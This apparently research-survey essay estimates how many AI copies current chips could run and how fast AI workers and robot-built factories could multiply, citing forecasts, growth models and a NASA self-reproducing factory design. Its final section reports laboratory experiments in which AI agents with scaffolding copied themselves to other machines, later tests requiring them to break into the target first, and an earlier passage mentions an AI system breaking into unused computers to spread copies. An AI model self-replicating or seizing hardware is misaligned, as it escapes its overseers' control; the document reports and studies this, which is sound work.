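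| Basis | Operations to train | Operations per second per copy | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Grok 4's training, GPT-5 at the pace of human thought | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.8 to 5 × 10¹² | 3 to 19 million |
| The same, with the tokens GPT-5 used per hour of human work | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 to 170 × 10¹² | 95,000 to 6 million |

The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, because chips tend to run further below their rated speed when serving a model than when training one. Denain and colleagues assume that OpenAI gets only 5 to 30 per cent of the rated speed when serving.

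The number of copies is inversely proportional to the tokens each uses for a given piece of work. If a developer lets the model reason ten times as long to get more reliable answers, it has a tenth as many workers. Long documents also reduce the number of copies. To produce each new token, a model consults a stored record of everything it has read and written so far, and as that record grows, it leaves less memory for other copies. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending on how much text each copy has to keep in view. Copies that work all day on one large project, as many human employees do, would be near the lower end.

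Denain and colleagues estimated how many AI workers one company could run on the chips it already uses to serve its models. They estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for serving, and that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. Dividing that output by 240,000 tokens a day per person gives 80 million workers. Using the token counts from METR's tasks instead gives between 2.4 and 24 million. They combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing the computing power of the same hardware by a common estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ operations per second, would have given only about 100,000.

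Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's stock of AI chips was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026, about 31 times what OpenAI was using to serve models. If all these chips ran models as efficiently as OpenAI's, they would support a little over 200 million workers, with the same enormous margin of error.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, reach a similar number with a different method. They estimate how many chips can be made with the high-speed memory that manufacturers will ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiply by the number of AI agents (continuously running sessions of a model that carry out tasks) that each chip can run at once. With the most capable models of autumn 2026, the agents would match the working hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has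 about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is cheaper to run, the agents would match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees. The agreement with the earlier figure is partly coincidence, since Li and Bye count chips that nobody has made yet and models that cost more to run than GPT-5.

None of these workers is a human-level AI, so the estimates count only hours of work that models can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave real tasks from its own office to six models, including the two strongest on its capabilities index, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. If a human-level system needed ten times as much computation per hour of work, Li and Bye's range for the most capable models would drop to between 14 and 70 million employees, which is still the workforce of a large country. If it needed a hundred times as much,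 the range would shrink to a small country's workforce of 1.4 to 7 million.

### How the copies would multiply

Karnofsky expects the first few hundred million copies to multiply by buying computing power with their earnings and by learning to run on less of it. The number of copies doubles if the available computing power doubles or if each copy needs half as much. He thinks the population could quickly reach billions.

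People have been improving both quantities without help from human-level AI. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest growth somewhat lower, at 2.6-fold over a year. But Li also finds that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over the same period, doubling every five and a half months, because newer systems run them more efficiently.

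The number of copies at a fixed level of ability can grow even faster. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the price of a given level of performance has fallen about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as many equally able copies every three and a quarter months. The human population would take more than seventy years to double at its present growth rate. In practice, though, customers move to newer and more expensive models, so they spend much of the saving on better copies instead of more of them.

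At current prices, the copies in Karnofsky's loop could earn much more than they cost to run. Denain and colleagues calculate that for $1 to $10, GPT-5 could do a debugging task that would earn a software engineer $50 to $100. If a copy could sell every hour of its work at the human price, an hour's pay would cover 5 to 100 hours of running time, a reproduction number of 5 to 100. But renting computers does not add to the supply, so once the idle machines are in use, a copy can get more computing power only by outbidding somebody else. That raises the price of computing, while the price of the copies' work falls, as it did for Hanson's contract lawyers. Once a copy earns only enough to cover its running cost, the population grows only as fast as manufacturers add chips or researchers make copies cheaper to run.

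The copies could drive this half of the loop themselves, since cutting that cost takes only research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell 2026) argues that economists' usual models make this look too easy. Unlike a second identical factory, which doubles the output of goods, a second team that discovers the same algorithm adds no new algorithm. More researchers help only if they can divide the problem into different parts, work on them at the same time and combine the results. Trammell points out that no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test the improvements, and some of those steps must wait for others.

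The loop's behavior therefore depends on how fast researchers, human or artificial, get better at dividing up their work. If this improves as quickly as the research effort grows, the usual result stands, and progress in algorithms can keep accelerating. If it improves more slowly, the acceleration is weaker, and if it improves too slowly, growth is exponential at a higher rate but doesn't run away. Trammell thinks automated research would probably still produce a technological explosion, but he notes hardly anyone has measured the relevant quantity. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work.

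### Workers without childhoods

Even if a population of AI copies grew at the same rate as a human one, its new members could start work much sooner. A newborn child adds nothing to the workforce for nearly twenty years, while other people have to feed and teach it. A country that needs more surgeons has to begin training them a decade ahead, and each one has to learn the whole craft from the start. A new AI copy begins with the same weights as the others and, as Trammell adds, can begin with the same working context, so nobody has to train it or familiarize it with the work.

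Learning spreads in the same way. If one copy masters a new tax code, the developer can in principle update the weights or pass on the notes so that every copy knows it. Denain and colleagues expect that millions of copies pooling their experience like this could acquire missing skills very quickly. The owner can also turn a million bookkeepers into programmers overnight, if the model is good at both jobs, and switch half of them off when demand is low.

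An owner can also run fewer copies at higher speed. *Counting AGIs*, a 2024 attempt to estimate the first population of human-level systems, opens with a passage by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances of it" at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 50 million at human speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will be able to run that many copies at that speed with 6 per cent of its computing power by the end of 2027, though the copies it describes are superintelligent. Faster copies suit work that must be done in sequence, because additional copies would only have to wait for one another.

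Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* gives the fullest account of a society built on such workers. It develops the idea of uploads from his 1990s essay and calls them ems, short for emulations. Most ems are copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people. For a short task, an em can split off a copy that works for a few hours and then ends or retires, which saves the cost of its rest. As in the earlier essay, wages fall. Humans can no longer earn a living by working, but those who own property or shares can become rich because the economy grows so fast.

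Hanson claims, partly on historical grounds, that this economy would double every month or so. By his figures, the doubling time of the world economy fell about 250-fold when farming replaced foraging and about 67-fold when industry replaced farming. A third fall of similar size would reduce today's doubling time of fifteen years to somewhere between three weeks and three months. Two earlier falls are weak evidence for a third, and they don't explain how the growth would happen. Copying workers would keep labour from limiting growth, but the economy would also have to double its computers, buildings and power supply every month, so Hanson's figure depends on how quickly machines could build more machines.

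The change would feel slower to the ems themselves. Hanson expects a typical em to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a calendar month would feel to it like more than eighty years. He suggests that the age of ems might last only a year or two of calendar time before another transition ended it. Each em is a copy of a human mind, faster but no cleverer than the original, so the book is a direct precedent for the claim that explosive growth does not require superintelligence. It is less useful as a guide to AI trained on text, whose abilities are far more uneven than a person's.

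### Copies that make the same mistakes

A million identical workers are less useful than a million different ones, because people who differ often notice what others have missed. Suppose that each member of a team of three gets a certain kind of question wrong 10 per cent of the time, and that their errors are unrelated. A majority vote would be wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. If the team were instead made up of copies that all went wrong on the same questions, the vote would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many of them voted.

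Trammell writes that even if every copy of a model were as clever as Einstein, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than "an Einstein and a Bohr". He considers the lack of variety among today's copies a severe limitation, but doesn't expect it to last, because artificial networks are far easier to alter than brains. Developers could train copies further on different material or let them learn from different experience, which should eventually make them more varied than a human team of the same size.

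Copies that have developed differently no longer share every skill, so some of the advantage of copying is lost. A developer can also add variety by mixing models from several companies, though models trained on much the same text may share some errors. Variety matters much less for routine work. A thousand identical bookkeepers can keep a thousand sets of books, and the owner can look for their shared blind spot and correct it once for all of them. A lack of variety therefore limits what a huge population could discover more than what it could produce, and it does little to limit the population's size.

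### Chips

The supply of chips limits how many copies could run, and factories cannot increase that supply quickly. Epoch AI finds that the four largest designers of AI chips took more than 90 per cent of the world's high-speed memory and advanced packaging in 2025, measured by value, so AI companies can no longer get much more of these by outbidding other industries. TechSpot's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* reports that analysts expect a memory shortfall of about 40 per cent at the end of 2027. It also reports that the chairman of SK Group, whose subsidiary SK Hynix is among the biggest suppliers, expects shortages until 2030.

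Larger expansions also take longer to organise. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing stock adds a year to the time between deciding on new capacity and having it. On that assumption, the scale of computing that a simple extrapolation predicts for around 2030 would arrive in about 2035.

All this rules out a population of AI copies that doubles every few days for long, however good the copies are at copying themselves. The population could still double every several months, because the chip industry has kept up that pace for years and software has improved as well. The shortage also doesn't reduce the number of copies that existing chips can run. If a human-level system finished training tomorrow and needed no more computing power to run than present models, data centres would already have the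 hardware for tens of millions of copies, though it would be busy with other work. The first jump in numbers would come from switching that hardware over, which could take days or weeks. After that, growth would depend on the slow production of new chips.

### Customers and owners

A company will switch its machines to running copies only if the copies earn more than the machines' previous work. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough work for the copies. If AI developers' revenues keep growing fivefold a year, they will reach roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But at current prices, selling only a fifth of the computing power that Li and Bye count would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion. Demand would have to grow faster than the current trend, which is already unprecedented for companies of this size, or there would be a glut of agents.

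Falling prices would help to clear a glut, since people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five had given AI some work that they used to give to a colleague or contractor. But each price cut also leaves a copy with less income to help pay for the next copy. Karnofsky suggests that copies could earn money by trading in financial markets. A few thousand expert traders might do very well, but a hundred million would be competing for the same mispriced shares.

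Much other work depends on things that do not multiply with the copies. A drug company that suddenly gained a million able chemists would have more ideas than it could test, and its clinical trials would take as long as before. AI managers could take over some of the work of deciding what the chemists should do, but the company would still have to wait for patients and regulators. This is a reason to expect numbers to rise first in fields where a computer can check the results, such as programming, and more slowly elsewhere, but I don't think it is a reason to expect the population to stay small.

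The developer itself might be the most eager user of the copies. Denain and colleagues estimate that the leading AI laboratories employ about 10,000 people in total, so the 7 million AI workers they think OpenAI could run would outnumber those employees 700 to one. A laboratory that assigned its copies to AI research would need investors who believed in the results, but it would not need to sell the copies' work.

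Whoever the customers are, the company that owns the chips decides whether copies run on them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of it that year, so a developer with a human-level system would have to persuade other owners to make room. Owners also need chips for other work. Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI uses about 44 per cent of its stock to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Copies controlled in this way would resemble farm animals more than bacteria. There are several chickens for every person because people want eggs and meat, and the number of chickens would collapse if people stopped wanting them.

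The owners' control makes the growth easier to stop but no less likely, because they can profit from running more copies. Governments could tell them not to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States, so the US government could limit much of this growth by itself. Karnofsky considers what would happen if people confined human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. He describes the result, in a phrase from the researcher Carl Shulman, as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Anyone who could buy or rent enough of the unused capacity, or an AI system that could break into it, could quickly create a large population of copies.

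## Machines that build more machines

The number of AI workers can grow only as fast as factories make chips for them, and the factories still depend on people. In an industrial explosion, robots under AI control would build the chip plants, the power stations and more robots, which would end that dependence. This requires no new science and no AI smarter than a competent person, but the robots would have to be able to do every job involved in making machines.

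### Extra machines need extra workers

A workshop with a hundred machinists and a hundred lathes gains little from a second hundred lathes. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of the economic arguments, use a standard formula that captures this:

Y = B × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines and buildings, and B reflects how well the economy uses both. If L stays fixed, doubling K raises output by only 23 per cent, and doubling output takes ten times as much K. If L and K double together, output doubles too. The intuition, from Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, is that with twice as much of every input, one can set up an identical copy of each existing production process.

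The human workforce grows too slowly to keep up with the number of machines, so investors soon run out of uses for extra ones. With robots, factories can make labor (L) as well.

### A simple model of growth

Suppose that robots supply all the labour, and count them as part of the capital stock. Let A be the output that each unit of capital produces in a year, s the share of output that goes into new capital, and d the fraction of capital that wears out. Each unit then adds sA to the stock every year and loses d, so the growth rate is

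g = sA − d

and the doubling time is 0.69/g, because 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

If sA is 0.8 and d is 0.1, g is 0.7 and the economy doubles in about a year. For example, this would happen if a million dollars' worth of machinery produced a million dollars' worth of goods a year, and 80 per cent of those goods went into more machinery. Wear of 10 per cent a year is reasonable. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), the first of a series of technical posts by Damon Binder, American equipment loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year and buildings lose 2 to 4 per cent. The other two assumptions are bolder. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, but in this example they reinvest four-fifths. The example also sets A at 1, but in 2017 the United States produced about $19.5 trillion of goods and services using equipment, structures and public infrastructure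 worth about $34 trillion, so A was about 0.57.

In a cautious case, A stays at 0.57 and people consume half of all output. Then sA is about 0.29, g is 0.19 and the doubling time is 3.7 years. This assumes that machines are no more productive than today's and that factories run the same hours as they do now. The economy would still double four times as fast as the world economy does now, but it would fall short of Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for explosive growth, a rise in world output of at least 30 per cent in a year.

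Both cases assume that A stays constant, which requires workers to multiply along with machines. With a fixed workforce, A falls as the number of machines per worker rises. An economy that started as in the first case would stop growing once its machines had multiplied about twentyfold, and its output would be only 2.4 times its starting level. Rich economies already operate close to such a stopping point. As Binder observes, most of their investment replaces worn-out capital.

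### From desk work to factory work

If human-level AI is defined by the work it can do at a computer, it may at first have no way to do physical work, but Binder argues that it would soon gain one. Some remote jobs demand real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects behave, so an AI system that could do every remote job could also operate a machine. People already do skilled physical work remotely. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and they have also built undersea structures and performed surgery remotely. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

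The argument is good for an AI that can do every remote job. It is weaker for today's uneven systems, which may master mathematics and accounting long before they can steer an excavator. In that case, a large population of AI office workers could exist for years before an industrial explosion began. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between the researchers Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, allows for such a period. It describes a first phase in which AI directs human labour, a second in which machines reproduce without people, and a third in which manufacturing is atomically precise. In the first phase, AI managers could get more out of human workers but could not increase their number, so the gains would run out.

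If robots become skilled enough, cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces human labour at $30 an hour. Such a robot would pay for itself in six weeks. The number of robots would not necessarily double that fast, because a robot's price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. To double every six weeks, the industry would have to build a second factory for every one it had and pay for it within weeks.

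### How fast the loop could turn

Binder's calculation takes the factories into account. It uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. A steelworks buys ore, coal and electricity, a machine builder buys steel and electronics, and both need buildings. Binder adds the equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out. He then looks for the mix of industries that lets them all grow at the same rate, as fast as possible. John von Neumann, who also designed the self-reproducing machine, worked out the mathematics for this problem. The resulting economy makes much more machinery and metal than the present one and far fewer consumer goods.

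If robots replaced all human labour and every surplus went into expansion, Binder finds growth of 0.59 to 0.95 a year, which means doubling every fourteen to nine months. The lower rate assumes factories run as hard as they could in an emergency, and the higher rate assumes they run every hour of the week. Both assume that robot bodies cost $30,000, that matching a brain takes a standard estimate of computing power, that mining needs twice as much capital as it does now, and that new buildings take six months to come into use. If people consume some of the output, growth falls to 0.32 to 0.57 a year, which means doubling every 2.2 to 1.2 years. Data from other rich countries give similar results.

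The price of robots and computing has little effect on how fast the economy could grow. If both cost ten times as much, an economy that ran its factories for the same hours as today would still double in just over two years, because most of its capital would be ordinary equipment and buildings that it would need anyway.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes that robots can change how they make things. They build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner and choose methods that use more labour, including old ones from tables that go back to 1947. With these changes, the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. This is plausible because engineers designed today's factories to save on human wages, which a robot economy would not pay.

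Erdil and Besiroglu start from the price of computing instead. In their model, savings pay for both ordinary capital and AI workers, and each AI worker costs c dollars in hardware and electricity. Growth is proportional to s × c^(−0.7), where s is the share of output saved, so a tenfold rise in c cuts growth to a fifth. At 2023 prices, hardware that matched a common estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $15,000 per worker. At that cost, the economy would grow by 30 per cent a year if it saved a fifth of its output, as many Western countries have done. The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, however. If a $30,000 robot covers the shifts of four people, the cost per worker rises to $22,500, and the economy has to save about 27 per cent of its output to grow as fast. If an AI worker cost $150,000, it would have to save its entire output. The result therefore holds despite moderate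 errors in c, but estimates of the brain's computing power differ by far more than a factor of ten.

The researcher Carl Shulman expects much faster growth. In the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, he points to living things that already turn sunlight and simple materials into more of themselves. Cyanobacteria can double in 12 hours and duckweed in a couple of days, while fruit flies, which have bodies, senses and small brains, can multiply a hundredfold within weeks. He takes these as proof that physics allows very short doubling times. Turning to machines, he estimates that a chip that cost about $30,000 had roughly the computing power of a brain, and a skilled worker paid $100 an hour would earn that much in 300 hours. The best solar panels take less than a year to generate the energy used to make them. He thinks that with further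 improvements in technology, the energy supply could eventually double in a month.

His interviewer, Robert Wiblin, objected that larger and more complicated organisms breed more slowly, and an economy is very complicated. Shulman agreed, but attributed the trend mostly to limited food and the time it takes to learn. Chickens with unlimited feed reach an enormous size in six weeks, which no wild bird could find enough food to do, and people spend years on an education that an AI system can copy. That answers part of the objection, but factories are still far worse than living things at copying themselves. The biological figures set an outer limit on what future technology might achieve, but they are poor evidence of what AI could do with engineers' current designs, which is the relevant case if AI never becomes much smarter than people.

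Forethought's researchers also use biology for their upper range, and in the podcast they discuss a case for doubling times of a week. Binder lists Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) as one of the studies consistent with his figure of about a year for the earlier stage, in which AI and robots have replaced people but use familiar technology.

### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a self-reproducing factory is more than forty years old. In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group considered how to industrialise the Moon without sending workers there. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes the group's proposal to land a 100-ton "seed". Mining robots would dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant would separate its elements, and workshops would make parts for other robots to assemble into more of the factory. Solar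 cells overhead would provide the power.

Freitas and Zachary (1981) assume that the seed factory can make 100 tons of its own components a year. If each factory builds one copy a year, after a first year for setting up, there are 512 factories after ten years, and together they produce about 51,000 tons a year. If the factories work together, each new part starts to contribute sooner, and output reaches about a million tons a year in the same time. This second case matches the simple growth model with A and s both equal to 1 and no wear, in which the factory doubles about every eight months. Freitas and Zachary chose the one-year replication time as a trial value, and they give no evidence that real machinery could achieve it.

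Its more useful contribution concerns what engineers call closure, or how much of itself a system can make. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had suggested that a factory could supply 90 to 96 per cent of its own needs. The rest, which the group called "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and might include microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. Making the last few per cent on site would require much more raw material. To obtain 90 per cent of the material for a kilogram of factory, the machines would have to process between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil. To obtain all of it, they would need 45 kilograms for a factory designed around 18 common elements, and nearly 3,000 for one that used 84 elements, as American industry did.

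The need for vitamins grows as fast as the factory does. If 5 per cent of each new factory comes from Earth, a complex that adds a million tons a year must import 50,000 tons of electronics and instruments. In the long run, it can grow no faster than the industry that supplies them. The group concluded that complete closure was possible in principle but that partial closure was more practical in the near term. It also admitted that nobody knew how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Closure is easier on Earth because the machines could start with all existing industry, provided that robots can take over every part of it.

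| Estimate | Doubling time | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.6 years or less | AI workers at $15,000 each; a fifth of output saved |
| Binder, with consumption | 1.2 to 2.2 years | Production methods of 2017; robots do all the work |
| Binder, everything reinvested | 9 to 14 months | The same, without consumption |
| Freitas and Zachary | About 8 months | Factory makes its own weight in a year; units cooperate |
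| Binder, redesigned production | 4 to 8 months | Methods suited to robots; everything reinvested |
| Shulman, energy supply | About a month | Large improvements in technology |

The estimates of around a year are the most relevant to growth without superintelligence, because they assume that technology stays the same. However, they are maximum rates for an economy that already has the right machines, which today's economy does not. Binder has also modelled the transition to such an economy, and he expects total output to take several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in the next two, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, because investors would compete with everyone else for machinery and builders.

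Binder discusses his work in the podcast Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*. A person who shared it remarked that his analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair criticism, because the tables show how fast an economy could expand if its owners chose expansion and robots could do every job, and economists doubt both conditions.

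### Tasks that machines cannot do

Most economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. The main theoretical reason is that different kinds of work depend on one another. As Erdil and Besiroglu recount, Aghion and colleagues showed in 2018 that growth can remain modest even when machines do nearly everything, because the few essential tasks that still need people limit total output. For example, a building site with tireless robot bricklayers will stand idle while it waits for a human electrician.

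Binder replies that people displaced by robots can move to the remaining tasks. If one task in twenty still needs a human, and the entire workforce moves to it, production can grow twentyfold before labour runs short. That is a little over four doublings, or roughly four years at the fastest pace, and he expects AI to learn the remaining tasks within that time.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on what fraction of the work can't be automated. If it were a third, output could only triple. The reply also assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining work, but a laid-off shop assistant can't immediately start servicing chip-making equipment. If AI never learned the last tasks, the explosion would be a single large jump, after which output would grow only as fast as the supply of suitable people, though a twentyfold jump within a decade would still be unprecedented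 in economic history.

Part of the dispute is about what to measure. Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, whereas most economists forecast GDP, which values goods and services at market prices. If machines become very cheap while haircuts and nursing still require people, those services will make up most of GDP and slow its growth. Robots could then double the number of factories every year while GDP grew much more slowly. Slower GDP growth matters for wages and living standards, but it would not prevent the rapid production of physical goods, including an army of drones.

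Binder also argues that a forecast of slow growth amounts to a forecast that full automation will not happen, and so is a claim about technology rather than economics. That goes too far, because people might have the technology and decline to use it. But he is right about forecasts that project present abilities ten years ahead, because they leave out the full automation that would cause the explosion.

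### Ores, energy and waiting

Metals would not run out soon. Iron and aluminium are plentiful in the Earth's crust. Copper is the hardest case, since the ores miners use have already fallen from 2 per cent copper in 1900 to about 0.5 per cent. Binder estimates that an economy ten times the present size would have to use ores with about 0.15 per cent. Below roughly 0.1 per cent, copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock, and extracting them takes a hundred or more times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker. Binder finds that declining ore grades would barely reduce growth over the first few doublings, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output.

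Energy is a more serious constraint. Building an economy four times the present size would use up nearly all the world's oil, and burning enough coal to replace it would wreck the climate. If the machines ran on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs, Binder expects a doubling time closer to two years than one. Shulman puts human energy use at about 10¹³ watts and the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere at about 2 × 10¹⁷. If machines captured 5 to 10 per cent of that sunlight, the energy supply could grow between 1,000 and 2,000 times, which is ten or eleven doublings. Waste heat would make the planet too hot for growth beyond that, so at a doubling a year, the explosion on Earth would end in little more than a decade.

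Fixed resources could also slow growth gradually, well before anything ran out. Suppose that doubling all the machines and robots raises output by only 87 per cent, because each new site is a bit worse than the last. In the model, A then falls by about a fifth for every tenfold expansion. An economy that began by doubling every year would take 1.3 years to double once it was ten times larger, and 2.3 years once it was a thousand times larger. Erdil and Besiroglu add that research could offset the decline, since a larger economy can support more of it. They object that hardly any arguments from scarcity include an estimate of the slowdown, which would settle the matter.

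Construction takes time, and this too reduces growth without stopping it. If a new machine starts work only after a delay of τ years, the growth equation becomes

g = sA × e^(−gτ) − d

In the case that doubled in one year, a six-month delay raises the doubling time to 1.3 years, and a two-year delay raises it to about 2.2 years. Factories usually take one to two years to build, although Tesla finished one in Shanghai in 168 days. The average delay is about half the construction time because builders commit materials gradually.

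Costly clean energy, long construction times and a population that wants to enjoy its wealth could together lengthen a doubling time of one year to four or five. These obstacles would have to be much more severe than any of the studies suggests to slow growth back to a doubling every fifteen years.

### Permission and customers

Erdil and Besiroglu take regulation more seriously than most of the nine objections they review. Governments could refuse permits for robots, power stations and mines, as many have for nuclear power. Binder and Shulman reply that one willing country is enough. Shulman imagines the United Arab Emirates allowing what the United States forbids and becoming a hundred times richer. He says nuclear power never offered such a strong incentive, because France could not sell its cheap electricity to the whole world and no country lost a war for lack of civilian reactors.

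This gives somebody a reason to go ahead, but a small country might not be able to get the equipment. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments acting together could keep those machines from a newcomer for some time. Erdil and Besiroglu think that preventing the explosion altogether would require states to coordinate worldwide and keep doing so as the cost of AI fell. They estimate about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100, but warn against putting much confidence in that figure.

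A reader of Binder's first post asked, if production doubles every few months, "who is buying a car every other day?" At first, the buyers would be people who don't have a car. Binder calculates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Output could therefore double at least three times before people ran out of things to want, though somebody would have to make sure that people without jobs could pay.

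After that, growth would need a different motive. Binder expects competition to provide it, because a country that reinvests everything soon overtakes one that consumes part of its output. If two equal countries can both grow at a rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvests everything and the other only half, the first has about twice the output of the second after two years. Other readers mentioned arms races, which have no natural limit. These motives are credible, but they make the later stages of an industrial explosion depend on rivalry between states, and countries that trusted one another could choose to stop growing once they had enough.

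### Robots and chip plants in 2026

Robots have been making robots for decades. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC announced a plant where industrial robots would build more robots with a staff of 100. The company expected its annual output to rise from $70 million to $300 million within five years, with 200 people, fewer than a tenth of the usual number. Even under this plan, output would have doubled only about every two and a half years. No explosion followed, because people still had to design the robots, program their movements, supply most of the parts and find customers.

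AI is beginning to change how robots are programmed. By August 2026, according to Binder, robots that had learned from recordings of human operators could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. The Chinese firm Unitree was selling a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. Full-sized humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, but Tesla was reportedly aiming to sell one for $20,000. AI was less advanced at management. Binder compared watching the AI model Claude run a small shop to watching a child with a lemonade stand, and his attempts to automate his own job had failed.

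Folding laundry is much simpler than fitting pipes in a half-finished factory or finding out why a furnace has stopped. Installation, maintenance and construction vary from site to site, and they are the parts of the loop that most obviously still need people. Binder says that the factories and machines for automated production do not yet exist, and that the machine tools to make them are in short supply. Better AI might quickly supply the missing skill, since much of the hardware is adequate. But the machines would take years to build, and human workers would have to build the first of them.

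Chip production may be the hardest step to expand. Shulman notes that TSMC, the leading manufacturer, had revenue of about $70 billion in 2022 and plant and equipment with a book value of about $100 billion. If TSMC had spent all its revenue on more plant and equipment at that value, leaving nothing for staff, materials or repairs, it would have doubled them in about a year. Real growth would be slower unless chip prices rose. Shulman expects they would, because a chip that could do a skilled professional's work would be worth far more than it costs now.

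One reader of Binder's post thought that chip-making was too complex, and its equipment too slow to order, for money to solve the problem, and that it might hold back the economy by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder answered that chips make up a small share of the capital in his model, so an economy could afford to make up for the wait by building far more chip plants than it needed at the time. He added that he had not studied the industry in detail and that his broad categories might hide a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that only the most advanced chips would be hard to scale up, and that older designs might be good enough for many purposes. An older chip can control a robot's motors, but it may cost too much to run the AI that directs the robot on one.

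## Experiments on AI systems that copy themselves

Factories that build factories exist only as designs, but AI systems have been making working copies of themselves in laboratories since late 2024. In the early tests, researchers gave the system a machine to copy itself to. In later tests, the system had to break into the machine first, and most recently researchers have explored how small and cheap the hardware can be. Because the researchers made the targets easy to break into, the tests can show whether AI systems can copy themselves, but they give only indirect evidence about whether a population of copies would grow.

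### Copying to a machine the researchers provided

In December 2024, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and Fan, 2024) reported that AI systems built on two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, had replicated themselves. OpenAI and Google had tested their own leading models and rated this risk at the lowest level. In March 2025, the same group, at Fudan University in Shanghai, tested 32 models and found that 11 could self-replicate, as reported in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025).

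A language model alone only produces text, so the group put each one inside scaffolding, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer and shows it the results. They told each system to replicate itself on another machine and gave it ten attempts. An attempt succeeded if the model and its scaffolding were running on the new machine, answered a greeting, and could keep running without the original. Two systems each succeeded seven times, and one of them used a model with only 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). A model with 14 billion parameters, small enough for a mid-range personal computer, succeeded three times.

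Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. A system that succeeds in seven of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40 to 89 per cent. A system with a true success rate of 25 per cent would fail all ten attempts about one time in eighteen, so a few of the 21 systems that never succeeded may have had some ability to copy themselves.

The conditions were generous, because the instructions included the credentials for the new machine and both "machines" were sealed-off compartments on one physical server. But the systems had to work out the procedure themselves, within 40 minutes or two hours depending on the size of the model, and the group had deliberately left some necessary software off the installation list.

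Pan and colleagues think the companies found so little ability to self-replicate because the companies' scaffolding did not bring out what the models could do. The Fudan scaffolding made a model explain its situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead before each action. The companies had not described their own scaffolding in enough detail for anyone to check this explanation. If it is right, a model that fails a replication test may later pass with better scaffolding and no change to its weights.

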